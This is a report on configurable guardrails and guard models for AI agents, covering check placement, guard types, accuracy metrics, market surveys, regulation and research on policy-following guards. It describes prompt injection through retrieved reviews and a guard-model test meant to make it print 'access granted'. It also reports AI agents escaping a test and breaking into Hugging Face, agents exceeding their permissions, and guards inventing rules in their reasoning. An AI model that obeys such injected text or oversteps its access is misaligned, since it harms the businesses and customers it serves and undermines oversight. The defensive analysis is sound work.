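# Configurable guardrails for AI agents and the market for specialised guard models

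## What AI guardrails and guard models are

An AI guardrail is a control outside a language model that checks, changes or blocks the model's inputs, outputs or actions. Companies first used guardrails to keep abusive or dangerous text out of chatbot conversations. They now also use them with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools rather than only answering in text. The tools are often wrappers around software that a company already runs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, gives sending an email and querying a database as examples. A single request from an agent to a tool is called a tool call. When an agent goes wrong, it may already have taken an action, such as sending an email, rather than only written a bad sentence.

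Some guardrails are ordinary program code, and others are guard models, which judge whether another model's input, output or action breaks a rule. A guard model runs beside the main model without changing it, so a company can add one to almost any system (Jiao and Anderson, 2026, *Agent Safety From Within*). A guardrail's policy is the written set of rules it enforces for one customer or application. Some policies list harms that nearly every company would want to stop, such as threats of violence. Others contain rules that make sense only inside one firm, such as who may receive a certain document or when a support agent may promise a refund. A configurable guardrail is one that a company can set up to enforce its own rules.

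Guardrails are separate from safety training, in which a developer teaches the main model itself to decline certain requests. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes using both. OpenAI trains its models to respond safely, then adds classifiers that look for unsafe inputs and outputs. A shop that rents a model usually cannot redo that training, and general safety training does not cover the shop's returns policy. The shop can write the policy into the model's instructions, but then the model has to check its own work.

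Guardrails also differ from the access rights that companies have long managed for their staff. In South's example, an access right lets an agent open a customer database, and a guardrail can then mask personal details before the records reach the language model. The term is used loosely, though, and many products sold as guardrails include rules about access.

### One request and four places to check it

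An online shop might have a customer-service agent that can look up orders, search the help pages and issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

A guardrail can check the customer's message before the main model receives it. Guardrails of this kind typically look for abuse, attempts to talk the model out of its instructions, and requests unrelated to the agent's job. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent with a guard that detects requests for help with maths homework and stops the run. A developer can also run the check and the main model at the same time, which shortens the customer's wait, but the agent may have already started work when the check stops it.

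To deal with the kettle, the agent fetches the order record, the refund terms and perhaps some product reviews. This retrieved material is the second place for a check, which matters because an outsider may have written part of it. A review could tell any AI that reads it to refund the full price to a different account. Hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads are known as prompt injection. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its open-source guardrail library, lists a separate type for this stage, the retrieval rail, which filters documents before they reach the model.

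The agent now proposes a tool call to refund a specific amount on an order. Before any money moves, a guardrail can check the amount, the account and the events that led to the request. A person can also review the call. In OpenAI's example, a tool that cancels orders is set to require approval, and the run pauses until someone accepts or rejects the call.

The reply to the customer comes last. A check on it can remove another customer's address or block a promise of compensation the shop does not offer.

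The division into four is a convenience, and suppliers divide the process differently. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, supports checks on user input, tool calls, tool responses and output, so retrieved material mostly falls under tool responses. NVIDIA adds a rail that steers the conversation. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points, including the agent's start-up and shutdown and the moments just before and after each call to the model.

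Where a check is placed affects what it covers. In a chain of agents built with OpenAI's development kit, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its underlying model. If a company sets a violence check only on the agent's input and output, Foundry does not scan the traffic between the agent and its tools for violence.

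### Permission rules, fixed-category guards and custom-policy guards

Ordinary program code enforces permission rules and gives the same answer to the same request every time. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, created a language called Cedar for writing these rules. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a call to a refund tool when the username is John and the amount is below $500. The system denies any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. AWS runs these checks at a gateway outside the agent's code, so they apply however the agent is built. The service that runs them became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Staff can write a rule in plain language, and the service converts it into Cedar.

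The refund example also shows how literal such code is. The written requirement allows a refund of exactly $500, but the Cedar rule blocks it because it only permits amounts less than 500.

A fixed-category guard is a guard model trained to detect a set list of harms. Microsoft's content filters in Foundry, for example, detect hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, and the customer chooses how severe the content must be before the filter flags it. Changing that threshold does not extend the filters to an unauthorised promise of a refund, which belongs to none of the four categories. Developers usually change what such a guard detects by retraining it. OpenAI explains that traditional classifiers are trained on thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, and that they infer the boundary between the two without being given the policy.

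A custom-policy guard takes the customer's policy as an input each time it judges something. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, receives a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum might use it to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find fake reviews. Shieldstral, a smaller model described in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), takes the policy as a yes-or-no question and returns a score. The shop could ask whether a reply promises a refund before anyone has inspected the kettle, and edit the question if its rule changes. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning through a policy takes time and computing power.

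These kinds of control can work together. In the shop, a permission rule would cap the refund, a fixed-category guard would catch a threat against staff, and a custom-policy guard would judge the wording of the reply. *Guardrails*, a catalogue in Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists moderation services with fixed harm categories, models that judge text against a user's written policy, and narrower detectors for prompt injection, personal data, invented facts and off-topic requests.

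### How to read an accuracy figure

Sellers use a few measures to describe the mistakes guard models make. Suppose a guard checks 1,000 messages, 50 of which actually break the policy. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless messages | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

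Recall is the share of real violations that the guard catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real violations, here 40 of 78, or about 51%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 0.63 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a guard cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing.

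Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, is 95.2% in this example, but a guard that never flagged anything would still score 95%.

The problem gets worse as violations get rarer, and in real traffic they can be very rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) reports self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts sampled. In a million prompts at that rate, the guard from the table would catch 320 of the 400 violations and raise nearly 40,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Precision drops this low even though recall and the false positive rate stay the same. A precision or F1 figure therefore means little without the share of violations in the test.

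Published results show the same gap between accuracy and F1. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a content moderation guard, on ATBench, a collection of recorded agent runs. Qwen3Guard classified 53.2% of the runs correctly, but its F1 was 7.3 out of 100. These figures imply that about 51% of all runs were safe ones it let through, and only about 2% were unsafe ones it caught. *StepGuard* presents a competing guard, but other researchers have found the same weakness.

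### From comment moderation to whole agent runs

Guard models developed from tools for moderating what people post online, such as Perspective API, which detects toxic comments. In 2022 Markov and colleagues described OpenAI's moderation classifier, which covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Meta's Llama Guard followed in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that existing moderation tools did not distinguish between a user's request and an assistant's answer, enforced one fixed policy, and could not be retrained by customers. Their guard was a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to sort prompts and responses into six harm categories. Meta released it as an open-weight model, so anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. Although Llama Guard was trained on a fixed list of categories, it also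 accepted others in its instructions, so the idea of a custom-policy guard is nearly as old as the modern guard model.

Guards that judge one message at a time can miss unsafe behaviour by agents. Jiao and Anderson give the example of an agent that is asked to review an invoice but pays it instead, to the right vendor and for the right amount. No message in the run looks harmful, and the payment is wrong only because the user never authorised it. *Agent Safety From Within* reports a test of this point, in which three guards judged pairs of agent runs that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. The guards did no better than chance at telling the unsafe run from the safe one, though they did clearly better than chance on pairs that differed in openly harmful content.

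Developers have responded with guards that judge the whole run, or trajectory, including the steps between the request and the answer. *AgentDoG* (January 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduced a family of such guards because an agent can do harm midway and still finish with a harmless reply. AgentDoG is still far from reliable, but it had the highest average score of the existing open guards that Jiao and Anderson compared across six tests, at 62.3 out of 100 against 52.2 for a later version of Llama Guard. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 for safe runs and the F1 for unsafe ones.

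A guard that examines a finished run can only report damage after it happens. StepGuard, published in August 2026, also checks each tool call before it runs. Zheng and colleagues report that, in simulated attacks on agents, StepGuard cut the average rate of successful attacks by 77.3% compared with no guard, while the agents' success at their ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. Earlier guards mostly check whether an agent is doing something forbidden. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (October 2026) addresses agents that fail to do something required. For example, the shop's agent might refund the kettle correctly but never file the safety report that the shop's policy requires.

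### Who supplies guardrails

Several kinds of organisation now offer these controls. Agent Security Index, a directory that describes itself as independent, listed 102 tools for securing AI agents as of 20 November 2026. It classed 17 of them as guardrails or prompt-injection firewalls. The rest do related work, such as managing agents' identities or recording what agents did. Of all 102 tools, 42 were open source and 28 were acquired or had a parent company.

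Specialist vendors, whose main product is safety or security controls for AI, include Lasso Security and NeuralTrust. Large security companies have entered the market through acquisitions. Check Point sells what used to be Lakera Guard, and SentinelOne owns Prompt Security. Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer guardrails as services on their clouds. Model developers such as OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI have released open-weight guard models, as have research groups such as the Shanghai laboratory. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) reported on another free family of guard models, which has four models built for threats in agent workflows, the smallest with 0.8 billion parameters. The groups overlap a good deal. NVIDIA, best known for chips, maintains an open-source guardrail library. LLM Guard is an open-source toolkit that the directory also marks as acquired or parent-owned.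 It was archived in July 2026 and has not been developed since.

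## What companies need from configurable guardrails

### Why one list of harms does not fit every company

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline's policy ruled out reductions after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for a partial refund and did not get it.

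The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's answer. Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

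The sum is small, and the chatbot may not have used a language model, since Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked. The mistake is still a good example of what a fixed-category guard lets through. A guard that had the airline's fare policy could at least have compared the answer with it.

A medical service will probably have the opposite problem. Its assistant has to discuss breasts, genitals and sexual function with patients, and a filter for sexual content may block the answers. The service could raise the severity at which the filter reacts, but that would also let through more messages harassing nurses. The service needs a rule that allows clinical description and forbids sexual remarks.

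Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran into this problem in July 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into its systems. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf later told a conference in Helsinki that safety restrictions on closed models prevented the company from using them to analyse the attack. Most companies would happily block text about hacking, but Hugging Face's security team had to work with it. The team switched to an open model that it could adapt and run on its own machines.

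Financial firms have even narrower rules. Regulators forbid them to promise returns, so an email guaranteeing 12% a year, the opening example in SiliconANGLE's *ZeroDrift applies small language model to prevent AI-generated compliance violations* (2026), is a serious violation. ZeroDrift is a startup that checks business messages before they are sent. Gillin's *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies* (2026) describes the version for AI agents that it launched in September 2026. The customer imports its policy documents, and a small language model picks out the rules in them, such as a ban on sending Social Security numbers. Staff then review the rules and choose which to enforce. Before sending a message written by an agent, the customer's software submits it to ZeroDrift. The service returns any violation with its severity and, depending on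 the policy, supplies corrected text, recommends a block or passes the message to a person.

ZeroDrift's product suggests what buyers ask for, but nobody outside the company can yet judge how well it works. The company claims that a preview of its model detects at least twice as many violations as general-purpose frontier models, but in August it declined to release the numbers. Its chief executive, Kumesh Aroomoogan, told SiliconANGLE, "We're not guaranteeing anything."

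### What buyers want and who asks for it

Several departments have a say in these controls. Check Point, which sells guardrails, published a survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals that Cybersecurity Insiders conducted in early 2026. According to TechInformed, 44% named the security team or its chief information security officer (CISO) as mainly accountable for AI security risk, 40% named a committee drawn from several departments, and 36% named the head of IT. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. In a survey by the consultancy PwC, a third of companies had a dedicated AI role such as a chief AI officer, according to Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026). These answers concern accountability rather than particular features, but each department's ordinary work makes its requests fairly predictable.

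Compliance officers, lawyers and the managers responsible for a policy want the guardrail to enforce their own rules, which they usually keep in documents written for people. ZeroDrift imports these documents from services such as Google Drive and Notion, so developers do not have to rewrite the rules in a special language.

Customer service and marketing managers want to change rules quickly because prices and offers change. In the Moffatt case, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023, almost three months after the conversation, that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. ZeroDrift's customers can switch a rule on or off while the application is running, without retraining a model.

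Whoever handles a blocked message needs to know why the guard blocked it. A support manager needs to know which rule the guard applied to tell a false alarm from a real violation, and a developer has to see where a badly worded rule went wrong before fixing it. The reason matters even more when the guard blocks an employee's message. When a person has written the message, ZeroDrift can block it, return it to the author with suggested changes, or leave it for a compliance officer to approve, but does not rewrite it.

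Security and privacy staff want to keep data in-house, but a guard that runs on a supplier's servers has to receive the messages the company is trying to protect. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes security practices, surveyed 340 people in financial services between January and March 2026 for *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance*. Of these, 61% named leaks of sensitive data through AI as a top concern, far more than named attacks on the models themselves. Anjuna, which commissioned the survey, sells technology for keeping data secure while software processes it, so it benefits from this finding. The worry is still reasonable. ZeroDrift, for example, uses its customers' metadata and decisions to improve its model, and a bank might well refuse those terms.

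Engineers and product managers care most about speed, because a check before each reply or tool call adds to the time a customer waits. Aroomoogan says ZeroDrift's checks take milliseconds, though Gillin notes that the company gave no measurements. Price also matters because the checks run constantly. At ZeroDrift's rate of one cent per check, checking an agent that sends a million messages a month would cost $10,000 a month.

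Auditors and compliance officers want records. ZeroDrift logs the original message, the rule it triggered, the action taken and the final text, which is roughly what an investigator would ask for after a complaint. Many companies could not produce such records for AI today. In the Check Point survey, 45% of respondents had written AI security policies, but only 14% actively enforced and audited them.

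Large companies also want different rules for different teams, and the request tends to come from the IT staff who run one system for everybody. A brokerage's sales agent must not promise returns, while an agent that helps engineers search error logs doesn't need that rule but might need a strict one about passwords. ZeroDrift lets customers attach specific regulations and policies to each API key, the credential that identifies an application to the service.

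These needs can conflict. A model that explains its reasoning takes longer, and keeping complete records requires storing more sensitive text. A company that runs a guard on its own machines keeps its data in-house but also has to maintain the guard.

### Legal duties in late 2026

Most of the duties that already apply to companies using AI agents are older and more general than AI law. Rivers found Air Canada liable under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, without needing any rule about chatbots. In December 2025 FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded them that their existing obligations cover generative AI and discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA advised firms exploring agents to consider extra controls, including access restrictions, action tracking and defined guardrails,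 according to a summary by the consultancy iason. GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* points out that this advice creates no new rules. But FINRA's examiners planned to look at how firms manage AI during 2026, which gives compliance officers a good argument for a budget.

The EU has postponed the part of its AI Act that would have created most of the demand for records and oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for employment decisions, now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The delay covers Article 26, which requires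 deployers (the organisations that use a system) to arrange human oversight and keep logs, among other duties. Agent Liability EU had listed that article in the spring among the provisions that would be postponed. An online shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk class anyway.

Other parts of the Act do apply. The general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, according to ComplexDiscovery. In May, Tech Jacks Solutions listed the duty to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot among those due that day. This duty falls on the system's provider, and a company that builds its own agent can be its provider. Two bans followed on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian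 regulator AKOS. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that deployers break the bans only by using a system for those purposes, while providers also need adequate technical safeguards. Every provider has to stop the same material, so the bans create more demand for fixed-category guards than for configurable ones.

Colorado repealed its AI Act in May 2026, before it took effect, and passed a narrower law on automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Deployers will then have to notify consumers in advance, explain adverse outcomes and offer a human review on request, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal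 and Replacement of Its Landmark AI*. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that they will have to keep records and that penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. A guardrail's log could help with the records, but a guard's reason for passing a message does not explain the company's decision about a consumer.

### Reported worry and incidents

Vendors run or sponsor most surveys on this subject. Steve Martano of the recruitment firm Artico Search, presenting a survey of 113 CISOs with the research firm IANS (2026), said that most data on AI risk "is based on vendor feedback".

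The two most detailed surveys about agents follow this pattern. In both, the sponsor paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts ran it online and interpreted the answers. Token Security, which sells identity controls for AI agents, sponsored one with 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these respondents, 65% reported at least one incident involving an AI agent in the previous year, and 82% had discovered agents they did not know about, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). The reported effects included data exposure (61%), disrupted operations (43%) and financial losses (35%). No respondent said there had been no material business impact. That is hard to believe of incidents in general, and suggests that respondents counted only incidents that caused harm.

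Zenity, which sells a security platform for agents, sponsored the other survey, which collected 445 responses in September and November 2025. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and only 8% said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described such violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, but that figure counts everyone who did not answer "never", including the 39% who did not report a violation either.

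In Zenity's two examples of the behaviour, a purchasing agent that should only have researched suppliers asked one of them for a quote, and a support agent meant to look up information began changing records. A permission rule giving the support agent read-only access could have prevented those changes. These incidents therefore show that companies need to control agents, but only some of them show a need for a guard model.

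The incident rates vary too much to rely on any single one. These surveys found rates of 65% and 47%, but only 20% of the financial-services respondents in the Anjuna survey reported a known AI security incident, and another 21% were unsure. In the Check Point survey, 54% had confirmed an incident, but that included employees using AI without permission and criminals using AI to write phishing emails. The surveys differ in industry and in what counts as an incident, and people who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer a survey about them.

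The answers about what happens when an agent exceeds its scope are more useful for designing a product. In the Token Security survey, 38% of respondents require a person to approve the action, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically. Many of these buyers seem to want a guardrail that can send an action to a person for approval. This fits the low trust in automation in the PwC survey, where fewer than a quarter of leaders would let AI agents contain and fix cyberattacks without human approval.

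Existing rules outside AI law also matter to these buyers. In the Zenity survey, 43% named HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, among the frameworks that most influence how they govern agents, while 37% named the US government's voluntary framework for AI risk. Only 31% had formally adopted a policy on agents, which a company must write before a custom-policy guard can enforce it.

### What companies have actually bought

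Far more companies worry about these risks than buy controls to address them. In the Check Point survey, 70% of organisations ran generative AI in production, but only 17% had broadly deployed runtime controls, which check inputs, outputs and tool use while an application is running. In the Token Security survey, 66% said they had clear guardrails for what agents may do. The 17% and 66% figures could both be accurate if many of those guardrails are written instructions that no software enforces.

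In the Check Point survey, 52% of respondents were increasing their budgets for AI security, though it is unclear how much of that money will go to guard models. As their main direction for the next 12 months, 37% chose consolidation around their existing platform vendors and 20% chose the best specialised AI security tools. That result calls for some care because Check Point is a platform vendor.

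Surveys not backed by guardrail sellers disagree about whether overall security budgets are growing. In PwC's survey, which ran from May to July 2026 and had 3,934 respondents across 71 countries, 84% of the security and finance leaders expected cyber budgets to grow. IANS interviewed 500 US security executives and found median growth flat, with 55% of budgets frozen or cut. AI was the most popular use for any new money, at 69%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*. That figure does not separate controls on a company's own agents from AI tools for the security team. Where budgets are flat, a company also has to cut other spending to buy a new guardrail.

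Sales figures, which are firmer evidence than intentions, show that customers are paying for AI security. Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security companies, had reached $170 million in annual recurring revenue from Prisma AIRS, its suite of products for securing AI, according to *Palo Alto Networks erreicht mit Prisma AIRS schon 170 Mio. USD jährliche* (2026), published in November. But the suite does several jobs, from scanning models for weaknesses to checking live traffic, so the total does not show how much customers paid for guardrails.

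The available figures do not show that companies spent more because of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to both technology buyers and vendors, updated its security forecast on 24 September. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* compared it line by line with the June version and found that Gartner had raised only its figures for firewall equipment, because of new encryption standards. The category that contains AI security was unchanged after adjusting for exchange rates. Forecasts can be slow to react, so this does not prove that buyers ignored the break-in. The Palo Alto figure came after July, but it does not show that the break-in raised spending either, because the company had other reasons for strong demand. Its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, pointed to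 AI-accelerated attacks and the number of newly discovered software flaws, according to MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock gets a fresh AI-fueled boost from earnings* (2026).

*The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) uses the break-in to open its account of what CISOs said about their priorities for 2027. It was written for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups. However, the advice experts gave after the incident would direct much of any new spending to things other than guard models. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said, "Guardrails are etiquette, and access control is law." In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, CSA recommends removing unnecessary permissions, monitoring agents and deciding who responds when one misbehaves.

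### How large the market is

In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending across the whole market for securing AI would be $2.835 billion in 2026 and $4.783 billion in 2027, divided as follows. The shares are calculated from Gartner's amounts.

| Segment | 2026, $ million | Share of 2026 | 2027, $ million | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 18% | 851 | 67.5% |
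| AI usage control | 433 | 15% | 749 | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 10% | 462 | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | 251 | 9% | 429 | 70.9% |
| Other | 1,368 | 48% | 2,292 | 67.5% |
| Total | 2,835 | 100% | 4,783 | 68.7% |

Gartner's $2.8 billion figure does not list guard models separately. A company might buy one as part of AI application security, which protects the AI applications it builds, or as part of an AI gateway, a server through which it routes its AI traffic to check it in one place. Usage control, which governs how employees use AI services, could also include one. Gartner calls application security the largest category, but "other" is more than two and a half times as big, and the announcement does not explain what "other" contains. The $2.8 billion therefore covers much more than guardrails. It may also leave out the free open-weight guards that companies run themselves, because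 it measures spending.

Securing AI accounts for about 1.1% of the $247.5 billion that Gartner, in its September forecast, expects to be spent on information security in 2026. Using the $239.8 billion total from an older forecast (Gartner, 2025) hardly changes that share. For 2030, Gartner expects about $16 billion for securing AI out of $372.8 billion, or roughly 4%. Large security companies can easily add spending this small to existing contracts, and a growth rate near 70% gives startups and investors a reason to compete for it.

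### Who might meet the demand

Specialist vendors hope to stay independent by enforcing customers' policies better than companies for which guardrails are a sideline. Large security companies could buy the specialists and sell the technology as part of a wider platform, and Gartner expects more such acquisitions. Model and cloud providers can build guardrails into the services companies already use to run their agents. Open-weight guard models may make detection so cheap that suppliers can charge only for the software and support around it. Most companies may also not need a specialised guard model, because permission rules could control what an agent does and a general-purpose model could judge the rest.

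## How a guard model applies a customer's own policy

### The task in exact terms

A custom-policy guard receives a policy and a record of what happened, and it returns the rules that the agent broke. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, define the task formally. A policy p is an ordered list of m rules, each with its own label:

p = [(ℓ₁, r₁), (ℓ₂, r₂), …, (ℓₘ, rₘ)]

Each r is a rule in ordinary language, and each ℓ is a label such as R1. The record c contains the user's requests, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the results that the tools returned, in the order they happened. The right answer is the set of labels for the rules that the agent broke:

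S*(p, c) = {ℓⱼ : c supports a violation of rⱼ}

An empty set means the agent complied. Each label is defined only within its own policy, so R3 could cover refunds at one company and passwords at another.

Suppose the shop's agent emails a customer's invoice to an outside accountant at the customer's request. If R1 in the company's policy lets the agent send invoices to any address the customer gives in the conversation, the agent has complied and the set of violated rules is empty. If R1 in another company's policy allows invoices to go only to the email address on the customer's account, the same action violates it and the set is {R1}. A guard that judges only the record would give the same answer in both cases, so it would get one wrong. Feng and colleagues illustrate the task with a similar pair, in which the request, tool call and delivery are identical and only the policy differs.

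The exact wording of a rule matters too. If the mail server rejects the invoice, the agent has broken a rule against trying to send it, but not a rule against sending it. The record may also include a customer's attempt to trick the agent, which is not a violation by the agent if it refused.

Developers can train a small classifier on examples the customer has labelled, give the written policy to a model that reasons about it, or train a small model on so many policies that it learns to apply new ones.

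### Training a classifier on the customer's examples

The oldest method is to train a traditional classifier. Staff label messages as violations or not, and developers train a small model to predict the labels. The model estimates P(y | c), the probability of a verdict y given the record c, without receiving the policy p as input.

A company with a new refund rule rarely has thousands of past violations to train a model on, so some suppliers generate examples. *DynamoGuard* (Lin, 2024) describes a product that Dynamo AI, a specialist vendor, launched in January 2024. The compliance team pastes in its policy, and the software writes borderline conversations that break it. Staff edit or reject these examples, deciding what the policy means in doubtful cases. The software then fine-tunes a small guard model on the edited set, and staff monitor the model on live traffic and can train it further.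 Lin, a vice-president at the company, claimed that it detected prompt injection two to three times better than leading language models, but gave no details of the test. Performance on prompt injection is also a poor guide to how well the product would enforce a refund policy.

But a classifier's labels go out of date when the policy changes. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, some replies that used to be violations become correct, and staff have to relabel the examples and retrain the model. A classifier is a better choice for a rule that rarely changes and has plenty of examples. OpenAI recommends its own policy-reading model when policies have to adapt quickly, the subject is highly nuanced, or developers have too few examples.

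### Giving a reasoning model the written policy

A model that reads the policy p at each judgment estimates P(y | p, c), so changing p can change the verdict y without retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way and comes in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It is an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments.

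The developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds the model's instructions, and the content to judge in the user message. The model writes its reasoning separately from its verdict. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high and choose the answer's format. A 0 or 1 is enough to decide whether to block a message, but the model can also return the label of the broken rule and a one-sentence explanation.

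OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from an internal test of applying several policies at once. The larger guard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI trained the larger guard. The extra training therefore added nearly 14 points and put a fairly small model slightly ahead of a leading model of the time.

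An answer counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy for that item, so a score below 50% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right for about 47% of items, if its mistakes were independent. With ten policies, it would need about 93% on each to do as well. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. On two public moderation datasets, where the model applied ordinary content rules, the larger version had an F1 of 82.9% on the first and 79.3% on the second, against 79.8% and 81.0% for gpt-5-thinking. None of these tests used an outside company's private rules.

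OpenAI says that a well-trained classifier can be more accurate than its reasoning model, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. To save both, it runs the reasoning model only on content that small classifiers have selected. It sets these classifiers for high recall because any violation they miss never reaches the reasoning model.

According to the report, the model's written reasoning can also contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy, so an auditor should not treat it as a faithful account of the decision. The model can also wrongly follow instructions in the text it reads. In a test where a user message was written to make it print "access granted" against its instructions, the larger version resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both worse than the general models they came from. OpenAI considers this less important because the guard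 is not meant to chat with users. But the content being judged goes into the user message, so an outsider who writes that content can give the guard instructions directly.

### Training a small model on thousands of policies

A small model can also read a policy each time it makes a judgment, if its developers have trained it to apply policies it hasn't seen before. The best-known example is DynaGuard, a family of models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters from the University of Maryland and the US bank Capital One.

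In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) started with about 500 handwritten rules on subjects such as discounts, health privacy and tone of voice. They used language models to expand these to 5,000 rules and removed the ambiguous ones. They then combined the rules into 40,000 different policies and had language models write conversations in which a business's chatbot obeyed or broke each policy. To label a conversation, they asked GPT-4o about one rule at a time, because general-purpose models judge rules best individually. DynaGuard had to learn the harder task of checking a conversation against all of a policy's rules at once.

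The researchers built 543 test cases by hand, with language models helping to write the dialogue, and used no rule from the training set. The training data and the test cases together are called DynaBench. Some cases are quite tricky. In one, a gym's policy forbids its chatbot to reveal when members have appointments. A user asks for slots before noon if a certain member has a session on 15 August, and for slots after noon otherwise. The chatbot offers 9 and 10 in the morning, which reveals that the member has a session that day. In another, the policy bans talk of shell companies, and the chatbot recommends a Cayman Islands firm that sells seashells, which is allowed.

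Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a deliberately hard sample of 743 training examples. They checked only 25 of the 543 test cases, agreeing with each other on all 25 and with the label on 24 (96%).

Before training, the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B had an F1 score of 26.7 out of 100 on the test cases. Training on ordinary safety data raised it to 33.3, while the same amount of training on DynaBench's varied policies raised it to 75.4. Learning to detect harmful text evidently does little to teach a model to enforce a company's own rules, such as one about discounts.

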